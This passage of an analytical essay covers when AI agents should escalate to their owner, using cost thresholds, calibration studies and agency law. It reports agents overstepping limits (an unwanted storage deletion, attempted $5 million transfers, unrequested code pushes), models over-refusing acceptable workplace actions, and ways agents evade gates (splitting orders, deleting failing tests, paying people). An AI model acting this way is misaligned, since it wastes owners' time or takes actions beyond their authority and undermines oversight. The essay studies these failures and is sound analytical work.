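An automated check can replace some questions without using the owner's attention. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 that it would have let through. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. Willison agrees that such a check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. The result is also less relevant to purchases, because a check for dangerous commands wouldn't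 stop an agent from buying the wrong chair.

To set a sensible limit, the owner needs to know roughly how q changes with the number of questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, and watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Planted errors measure q directly, but slowly. If the owner caught six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Each test also costs the owner $2 and adds to the load it is meant to measure. So a small firm may do better to record how long each review takes, which costs the owner nothing.

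## Whether language models apply the threshold

So far the design firm's agent has made no mistakes in estimating p, the chance that the owner would refuse, or in comparing it with the threshold. An agent built on a language model can misjudge p, or it can estimate p well and still act when it should ask. The experiments below suggest that the comparison is much easier to fix than the estimate.

### Eight models and four kinds of decision

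DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested both steps against the basic rule, which is to ask when p > c / D. They counted a decision as an error if the person would have made it differently, so p is the chance of error.

The four main datasets record people's real decisions: whether hotel guests kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A model first predicted the person's decision. To help, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human.

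All eight models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but they started from very different rates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and calculated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the line had to be extrapolated past 100%, which implies that they would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

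Each of these accuracies implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a question. The last row gives the right ratio for the $200 crypto transfer if the owner catches every mistake.

| Accuracy at the threshold | Chance of error | Implied cost ratio D / c | D if a question costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 46% | 2.2 | $4.35 |
| 91% | 9% | 11 | $22 |
| 99% (crypto transfer) | 1% | 100 | $200 |

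The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a firm that used one of these models without stating costs would get whatever ratio the model happened to have. At a 4% chance of refusal, even the model with the 91% threshold would usually send the $200.

The researchers also removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and measured how often each model escalated. They then found the stated accuracy that produced the same escalation rate and treated it as the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's estimate appeared well calibrated on average, at 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low, on a set of loans, to 27 points too high, on a set of Wikipedia comments.

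### Stating the cost

In the next part, the models were told that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the best policy is to escalate when the chance of error is above 25%. This table shows how often two of the models made the correct choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
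| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are hard to interpret, because the prompts used there did not state that the ratio was four. The other two rows show that a stated cost helps more when the model can reason about it before answering. Even then, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

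DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju nearly eliminated these errors by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that subtracted the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then made between 98.3% and 100% of decisions correctly, including on the film ratings, which they had left out of the training. But they tested it on the same six cost ratios they had used in training, so the results don't show how it would handle a new one.

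Without the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the procedure and multiplied correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, a guess of 80% gives the right answer almost whatever the true accuracy, because an agent should escalate unless it is at least 98% accurate. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the same guess nearly always leads the model to implement rather than escalate, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct.

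So the model learned to do the arithmetic, which ordinary software could do, but got no better at estimating p. The owner of the design firm needs the most help with p, because no prompt will state the chance that a contractor's address is wrong. A model that guessed 20% for everything would ask about the chair, the crypto transfer and the deletion alike. If it guessed 1% for everything, it would send the crypto transfer to a stranger without asking.

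The study also leaves out most of what makes the firm's decisions hard. Each prompt fixed one cost ratio, so the study did not test whether models can infer that a $2,000 payment calls for more caution than a $200 one. No task included an irreversible act or a first-time counterparty. Because the recorded human decision always counted as correct, the catch rate was in effect 100%.

### A penalty and a threshold are different instructions

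In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for an error much more widely. Models could answer an exam question or leave it blank. A correct answer earned 1 point, a blank earned 0 and a wrong answer lost up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, which is close to the standard for the crypto transfer.

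The models answered nearly every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence rightly didn't change with the penalty, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues then had a program apply the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the hardest of the three exams, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. But every score stayed below zero because the models were overconfident, so each would have done better by leaving the whole exam blank. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average. If the confidence estimates are bad enough, a program that applies the threshold perfectly can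 still do worse than a rule of always asking.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives a more favorable picture of the comparison step. The researchers first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave the models the option of not answering. The less confident a model had been, the more likely it was to abstain. To test whether confidence was the cause, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it towards the pattern found in confident answers made the model abstain less, and pushing it the other way made it abstain more. In a final test, they told the models to abstain below a particular level of confidence, which they varied, and the models used their confidence to follow the instruction.

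The two studies used different models and questions, but the instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave them a penalty and left them to work out the threshold. If that's the reason, the firm's software should calculate that the crypto transfer requires 98.9% confidence and give the agent that figure instead of the dollar loss.

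Applying the threshold would still require an agent that can tell 98.9% confidence from 96%. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to put their confidence into words using ten categories, each ten percentage points wide. The firm's 4% risk for a new payee and a 0.5% risk for an old one would both correspond to the top confidence category, although the agent should ask about a $200 crypto payment only at the higher risk.

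### Agents that predict their own success

Agents that use tools seem to be overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of completing a task. Some predicted 77% and succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the agent started tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after it had finished, even though the agent had less information. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work produced the best-calibrated estimates. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that tools such as web search make overconfidence worse, because the agent gains confidence from noisy results.

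*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence works for ranking cases but needs recalibration before anyone treats it as a probability. An owner who allows ten questions a week could still use such a ranking to help choose among payments of similar size. But comparing p with c / (qD) requires an actual probability, and recalibration requires data. Kumaran and colleagues used a separate set of 1,000 questions to calibrate their models. Supplying 1,000 answers at $2 each would cost the owner $2,000, and refusal records would still miss whatever the owner overlooks.

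Training can improve the estimates directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state the probability that the whole task will succeed, and rewards them for accuracy. But the chance that an action will succeed is different from the chance that the user would refuse it. PocketOS's agent set out to delete a storage volume and succeeded in nine seconds. A perfectly calibrated forecast would have put its chance of success close to 100%, even though Crane would almost certainly have refused.

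*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains a model to ask for help when a coding or database task lacks necessary information. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks after training, and training on one kind of task also improved its performance on the other. The training reward combined the share of questions that were useful with the share of missing details that the questions uncovered. It gave no extra weight to questions that would prevent a large loss, so this training alone wouldn't teach an agent to be more careful with $5,000 than with $50.

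### Do agents ask more when the act changes something?

In the tests so far, the main consequence of a wrong decision was a lower score. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models with working tools in simulated environments, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change gives it a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a failed tool. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked.

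In about half the pairs, the task was to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. In the others, it was only to provide information. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that didn't, whereas an agent that weighed consequences might hold back more often when a change was involved. Liu and colleagues conclude that the prospect of changing something doesn't make models more careful.

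That may be too strong. The two groups contained different tasks, and the flaw in each task was serious enough that an agent should have held back even if little was at stake. So the agents may have had adequate thresholds but underestimated p. Some details suggest this. In tasks where the problem appeared partway through, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the warning sign. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

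The bank transfers are harder to explain this way. Three models tried to send $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. If a question costs $2, asking catches 90% of the payments the owner would refuse, and lost money can't be recovered, an agent should ask about a $5 million payment when the chance of refusal is more than 1 in 2.25 million. No agent could justify an estimate below that, so the amount alone was reason enough to ask.

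### The opposite mistake

Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, found models far too cautious. They tested 30 combinations of model and settings on 106 workplace situations in which an agent was about to act. They gave the model the available evidence and asked whether the action should go ahead or wait for a person. The models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those that should have waited.

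The models did worst when an act looked dangerous but the evidence had already resolved the concern. One situation was based on the controversy over Apple Card credit limits, except that the fairness checks were complete and signed, and all 30 combinations still held it. The exact rates are uncertain because the benchmark's owners wrote the answer key. When Serdar and Mertayak used the majority view of three other raters instead, wrong holds rose to 41.1% and wrong approvals fell to 0.36%. The prompt may also have encouraged caution, since it told the models to ask about materially risky acts and gave "external", "sensitive" and "costly" as examples.

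Whether this caution is excessive depends on what the mistakes cost, which the study doesn't model. Suppose the design firm's agent made both errors at these rates and the owner would refuse 4% of its acts. Unnecessary questions would cost about 54 cents per act, and wrong approvals would cost the same only if each one lost about $1,350. The agent would be asking too often about payments of a few hundred dollars, but its caution would be about right for the $5,000 deletion without a backup. Serdar and Mertayak weight errors by how hard the act is to reverse, but the largest weight is just four times the smallest, and they apply the weights only to the scores, so the models never had to adjust their own thresholds.

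Gemini 3.1 Pro made opposite mistakes in the two experiments. In AgentAbstain it did 90.5% of the tasks it should have done but held back in only 65.4% of those it shouldn't have. In SteerBench-Work, with reasoning set to high, it held 41.1% of acceptable acts and allowed none of the 50 unacceptable ones. The two tests used different scenarios and also set the model different tasks. SteerBench-Work showed it a single act and asked whether to allow it, while in AgentAbstain it was carrying out a task and had to notice the problem unprompted. A firm could therefore have a second model judge each large payment in isolation, though it should expect more unnecessary questions.

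More reasoning didn't reliably help in SteerBench-Work. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of wrong holds from 14.3% to 30.4% but lowered GPT-5.4-nano's from 80.4% to 44.6%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that reasoning helped most when the prompt stated a cost, and the SteerBench-Work prompts stated none.

### Handing over to a stronger model

The threshold from Shaikh's August 2026 paper that came up earlier applies once the small model has finished its answer. Before that, the small model updates its chance of being right after each token, roughly a word or part of one, and can hand over at any point, though never to a person. If n tokens remain and each costs k to produce, a simple comparison of handing over now with finishing alone adds one term to the threshold. The small model should hand over when its chance of being wrong exceeds

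(1 − q) + c / D − nk / D.

As before, q is the larger model's chance of being right, and c is the cost of handing over. The new term makes the small model hand over more readily at the start, when doing so can still save most of the work.

In Shaikh's simulation, this rule handed problems over too early. It handed over 62% of them after a single token and got 93.4% right overall. A rule that allowed for what later tokens might reveal got 96.0% right at a lower cost. But that advantage was of little use when Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look confident. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over fewer problems when it should have handed over more.

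Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 programming tasks with a small and a large version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold, the small model handed 37% of the tasks to the large one, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. This took slightly less computation than letting the small model finish every task, because the small model abandoned many failing answers early. The test used one pair of models and didn't try the patient rule.

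The small model can safely start an answer and abandon it later, because doing so wastes only a little computing time. An agent partway through a series of crypto payments can't take back the ones it has sent, so the formula would have to include the loss from each completed payment before it could apply to them.

### A separate predictor of errors

If a model's own estimate is unreliable, another program can make it. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did this for content moderation, where language models judge whether posts break a platform's rules and people review the doubtful cases. They trained a simple statistical model to predict when the language model was wrong. Its inputs included the probability the language model gave each verdict, its stated confidence, and whether it attributed its doubt to missing evidence or to a gap in the rules. They report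 a better tradeoff between accuracy and cost than with existing methods.

Bachar and colleagues' cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the full cost of each uncaught error and also subtracts that cost for each caught one. Measuring all costs from a common baseline, as Elkan recommended, would prevent this. Reviewing a post costs 0.64 times as much as an uncaught error, so a reviewer should look at a post when the chance of error is above 64%, but the formula puts the threshold at 32%.

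The general approach suits the design firm better than asking the agent how sure it is. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise finds that giving agents calibrated probabilities is key to deciding well when more information is worth gathering. For a new payee, the firm's software could supply the 4% and update it from the owner's answers. The agent would then only report facts that might change that figure, such as an invoice whose payment address differs from the last one.

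## Weighing the factors together or asking whenever one is present

A designer who doesn't trust an agent's estimate of p can choose a rule that relies on it less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a formula in which the agent escalates if any of three fixed conditions is met: its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. The accompanying text also lists actions outside the agent's defined scope, which the formula omits.

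*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, has a similar rule. The agent contacts a person if its confidence in its next step is low, if the step has irreversible side effects, or if it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed steps. Deleting a database and transferring funds both count as irreversible, whatever the amount. (An agent that is stuck needs help, not permission, so the weighted rule has no equivalent of that condition.)

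A rule that makes the agent ask whenever any one factor meets its threshold doesn't let one factor make up for another, so the agent sometimes asks when it shouldn't and sometimes acts when it should ask.

### A $1 payment and a $480 order

Suppose the design firm's agent must ask if its confidence is below 95%, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than $500. The *Guide* measures confidence as the chance that an action will succeed, but PocketOS's agent succeeded at a deletion nobody wanted. Here, confidence therefore means the chance that the owner would agree, or 1 − p. If asking costs $2 and has a 90% catch rate, the agent asks under the weighted rule when p × D is more than $2 / 0.9, or about $2.22.

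Suppose an agent is about to send $1 in crypto to a contractor it has paid for years. The payment is irreversible, so under a rule to ask whenever one factor is present, the agent must ask. If the probability p that the payment is a mistake is 0.5%, the expected loss is half a cent, while asking takes $2 of the owner's time. Cost alone can't justify asking at any value of p, because the owner can't lose more than $1.

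The agent also wants to order office furniture for $480 from a new seller. The seller accepts cancellations but keeps half the price, and canceling would take $10 worth of the owner's time, so D is $250. The agent puts p at 4%. The order passes every gate, because the agent is 96% confident, the owner can cancel, and the price is under $500. But the expected loss from ordering without asking is $10, while asking would cost $3 on average, including $2 for the question and $1 for the mistakes the owner misses.

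Tighter gates would catch the furniture order but make the agent ask more unnecessary questions. An act can pass the current gates with a 5% chance of refusal and a D of almost $500, which is an expected loss of nearly $25. To keep the expected loss below $2.22 for every act that passes, the firm would have to cut the budget to $44 or raise the required confidence to about 99.6%. The lower budget would make the agent ask about the $200 chair, where the expected loss is only $1.20, and the higher confidence requirement would make it ask before buying a $5 stapler from any new shop.

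On a graph of p against D, the acts that pass the gates fill a rectangle, while the weighted rule separates acting from asking along a curve. If the rectangle is small enough to fit under the curve, the agent will ask about many acts that don't need a question.

The main argument for weighing is that it uses questions where they prevent the most harm. If the firm makes 100 of the $1 payments and ten of the furniture orders in a month, the costs are:

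| Rule | Questions | Cost of questions | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 100 | $200 | $100.05 | $300.05 |
| Weighted | 10 | $20 | $10.50 | $30.50 |

This example exaggerates the difference because it includes only acts for which the rules give different results. But it leaves out the approval fatigue that 100 questions about $1 payments would probably cause. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that confirming every action can remove the value of delegating. It recommends asking people when their judgment would change the decision, and leaving other checks to code when code is faster and more reliable.

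### When the estimate is wrong

Gates do better when the agent badly underestimates p. Suppose the agent wants to send a contractor $2,000 in crypto and puts p at 0.1%. The expected loss is $2, just below the $2.22 limit, so under the weighted rule it sends the money. If p is really 4%, the expected loss is $80, and asking would have saved $70 on average. If the estimate is right, asking loses 20 cents on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if there is even a 1-in-350 chance that p is really 4%. An agent that allowed for errors in its own estimate would ask too, but language models are often overconfident, so the designer can't rely on the agent to do so.

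The confidence gate also needs an estimate of p, so it has the same weakness. But overconfidence gets an agent past only that gate. The agent still has to ask when the payment is irreversible or over budget.

Gates are also easier to audit. An auditor can compare the payment log with the list of approvals, and a single $600 payment without an approval proves that the agent broke the rule. Under the weighted rule, one unauthorized payment proves very little, because an agent that estimated p at 0.1% may have been right and unlucky. The auditor would need thousands of similar acts to check the estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that every tool call contains an implicit decision not to ask, and for those acts there is no answer from the owner on record. The auditor would have to go back and ask about a sample of them. (An audit of the gates shows only that the agent followed them.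 The furniture order would pass.)

A gate is also harder to argue around. A fake invoice with a convincing explanation can lower a model's estimate of p, but it can't change the amount that ordinary software reads from the transaction. The *Guide* makes this point about automated software tests, whose pass or fail result "the model cannot argue around", but warns that an agent might delete a failing test to get a pass. An agent could similarly get around a $500 budget by splitting a $900 order in two.

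*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes how an agent can get around technical limits by paying a person to do what it can't. If the design firm's agent paid a freelancer $40 to log in to an old account and delete its contents, the gates would classify this as a small purchase.

### The gates in ChatGPT's agent

OpenAI set rules by type of action when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, in July 2025. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI trained it to get permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases. The user had to watch during certain critical tasks, such as sending emails, and the agent was supposed to refuse bank transfers. AARP, an American organization for older people, describes the same rules for purchases and transfers, but says the agent asks permission before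 sending an email. Neither account mentions a rule for deletions, and OpenAI may have changed these rules since.

As described, the rule for purchases doesn't depend on the amount or the seller, so the agent would ask before buying either a $5 stapler or a $5,000 computer. Whether it asks depends on what counts as a real-world consequence, and PC Gamer's writer wonders how narrowly OpenAI defines that.

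Refusing bank transfers is stricter than a gate because the user can't approve the transfer. Suppose the design firm's owner needs five minutes, worth $5, to make a $200 wire transfer by hand. With p at 4% and D at $110, a refusal costs $4.80 on average and a question costs $2.44. The refusal wastes a little of a single user's time, but a developer with millions of users might accept that waste to avoid a few very large losses and give attackers less to exploit.

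OpenAI says it trained the model to follow these rules. If nothing else enforces them, they lack one of the main advantages of a gate, because a model that misreads a page or believes an attacker may not recognize that it is making a purchase.

The *Guide*'s sample code puts the approval check in the surrounding software instead. Each tool has a setting for whether it needs approval, and the setting is on for the tool that runs Python code. The software can enforce this reliably, but the agent then has to ask before running any Python program, whether it adds up invoices or deletes a folder. In Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, an automated check now replaces most permission requests by default.

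### Gates for the worst acts, weighing for the rest

A designer can combine the two methods by requiring a question for every act with a D of $1,000 or more and using the weighted rule below that. This is how the combination handles the three examples:

| Act | Estimated p | D | Gates joined by "or" | Weighted rule | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 crypto payment to a known payee | 0.5% | $1 | Ask | Act | Act |
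| $480 furniture order | 4% | $250 | Act | Ask | Ask |
| $2,000 crypto transfer, p underestimated | 0.1% | $2,000 | Ask | Act | Ask |

The $1,000 gate has the same effect as a minimum value for p. If the agent treated every estimate below 0.22% as 0.22%, the expected loss would reach $2.22 at $1,000, and the weighted rule would make it ask about everything above that. The designer can therefore base the gate on the smallest chance of refusal the agent could ever have good evidence for, instead of choosing it arbitrarily. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the gate belongs at about $2,200.

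This gate adds few questions if the agent estimates p sensibly. With the design firm's prior, a payee would need 425 approvals and no refusals before p fell to 0.22%, and few contractors will get that many. For payees with fewer approvals, the weighted rule would already make the agent ask about a $1,000 crypto payment. The gate mostly affects agents that set p much lower than their experience justifies.

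The agent also doesn't need an estimate of p when D is below $2.22, because it should never ask about those acts. The estimate therefore matters only when D is between $2.22 and $1,000.

A gate based on D can fail because D can also be wrong. PocketOS's agent treated its deletion as affecting only test data, so it would probably have entered a small loss for D and passed the gate. For deletions, the gate should depend on something software can check, such as whether a tested copy exists outside the volume. Sending files to outsiders needs its own gate because the loss is so hard to estimate. For payments, the software should apply the gate to running totals.

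### A small loss isn't permission

The combined rule still treats a refusal as one drawback to weigh against others. Someone could object that the owner's consent can't be weighed this way, because the money and the firm belong to the owner, so an agent that exceeds its authority wrongs the owner even if the loss is a few cents.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegating to agents, includes an example of this complaint. A user asked a coding agent for a couple of small changes. The agent made them, then committed and pushed them to the project's shared copy without asking. The user wrote that this "wasn't catastrophic", but found it frustrating that the agent had decided for itself. D doesn't measure who made the decision, so it doesn't capture this complaint, though one account can't show how common the reaction is.

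An agent following the weighted rule may even do something that its owner would probably refuse. Suppose a shop offers a faster delivery slot for $1, and the agent thinks there's a 60% chance that the owner objects to paying such fees. If the owner wants the slot, missing it would be as bad as losing $2. The average loss is 60 cents if the agent buys the slot, 80 cents if it does nothing and $2.06 if it asks, so it buys the slot.

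Legal writing on agents supports the objection. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality and not as a substitute for the principal. She traces the legal requirements for agency partly to the grave effects an agent can have on the principal and partly to the principal's personal autonomy. Avoiding losses would serve only the first of these. (In American law a computer program can't itself be an agent, so agency law applies here only by analogy.)

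### What the agent reasonably believes

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, is the main American statement of agency law. Under section 2.01, quoted in Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants it to take that action. The agent must base this belief on what the principal has said or done, which the section calls the principal's "manifestations".

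Under Section 2.02, that authority covers acts that the principal has designated or implied, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, the agent must follow that meaning. Otherwise the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to the principal. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of an agent driving a package across the country, who may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf without asking because the trip requires it.

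This test sets no fixed amount, so a $5,000 payment can be within the agent's authority while a $1 payment is outside it. But according to the section's commentary, even if an instruction leaves room for discretion, an act's consequences for the principal may be a reason to doubt that the principal meant to allow it. The commentary lists three kinds of act that should make a reasonable agent doubt this: crimes and other legal wrongs, acts with no prospect of economic benefit to the principal, and acts with significant legal consequences separate from the transaction the principal asked for.

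The Kentucky Supreme Court relied on this commentary in *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises* (2012). A woman with power of attorney for her mother signed the papers to admit her to a nursing home. Among them was an optional agreement to settle any dispute by arbitration instead of in court. The power of attorney gave the daughter "full and complete power" to do whatever was necessary, but the court held that this covered only her mother's property, finances and medical care. Giving up the right to sue was a separate matter, and the daughter had no authority to do it. (The US Supreme Court later struck down a stricter Kentucky rule that grew out of this case, because it singled out arbitration agreements.)

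An agent that shops online could face the same choice. Suppose the design firm's agent buys the chair and also ticks a box to accept an optional arbitration agreement. Accepting the agreement involves no payment, so the expected loss looks like zero and the weighted rule would not make the agent ask. The legal test would, because an instruction to buy a chair does not suggest that the owner wants to give up the right to sue. The *Ping* court noted that other courts had found authority where the nursing home required the agreement for admission. By the same reasoning, an agent might have authority to accept terms that a shop requires from every buyer.

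The commentary also suggests that p rises with D. The more serious the consequences of an act, the less an agent can assume that a general instruction covers it. An agent that estimates p from the wording alone and then multiplies by D will ask too rarely about serious acts. Raising p for serious acts doesn't count the loss twice, because the size of the loss is also evidence about what the owner meant.

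### Is the threshold just an estimate of authority?

A defender of the threshold could reply that p already measures consent. Human agents can't be certain what their principals want either, and the law requires only that their belief be reasonable. An agent that goes ahead with 1% doubt believes it has permission rather than treating consent as something to trade off, and it asks when a mistake would be serious enough to justify checking. If the agent's belief is reasonable, the legal test can give it authority even where the principal would have refused.

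This reply works for acts like buying the chair, where the owner gave an instruction and only the details are in doubt, but it fails for the $1 delivery slot. An agent that thinks the owner would probably refuse can't reasonably believe that the owner wants the act, however cheap it is. To estimate only authority, the rule would need an upper limit on p that stays the same however small D is. The law gives no number, but 20% would be a cautious choice. The limit would matter only for acts with a D below about $11, since above that the weighted rule's own threshold for asking is already 20% or less. When p is over the limit and the act isn't worth a question, the agent should not do it.

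The reply also fails when the agent predicts the owner's wishes without any instruction to base the prediction on. Suppose the agent notices that the firm has $3,000 in an account that pays no interest. It is 99.9% sure that the owner would like the money moved to a savings account at the same bank, and the owner could move it back for free. The expected loss is almost nothing. But the owner only asked the agent to pay invoices, and has said or done nothing to suggest that it may manage savings too. The agent doesn't have permission to move the money, even if it is right about what the owner would say.

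So the agent should check whether an act is within scope before doing the calculation. If the owner has forbidden the act, the agent shouldn't do it, and if no instruction covers it, the agent should ask or leave it alone. The *Guide* includes this condition in its text but not in its formula. Summer Yue's instruction not to delete anything until she said so should have stopped the agent, even if every email was recoverable. When an agent relies on other agents and services, Gong applies a similar test to the whole chain, asking whether every economically important step stayed within the principal's mandate.

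Owners can also agree to a threshold in advance, since DeMott explains that the parties to an agency relationship can define its scope by agreement. Auction houses' contracts, for example, let them consult experts about a work even if the seller objects. An owner could likewise tell the agent not to ask about fees under $5, which would authorize it to pay for the delivery slot. But the instruction needs to be specific. The Kentucky court read "full and complete power" as limited to the subjects the document listed, and an agent told to pay the bills and use its judgment should read its instructions just as narrowly.
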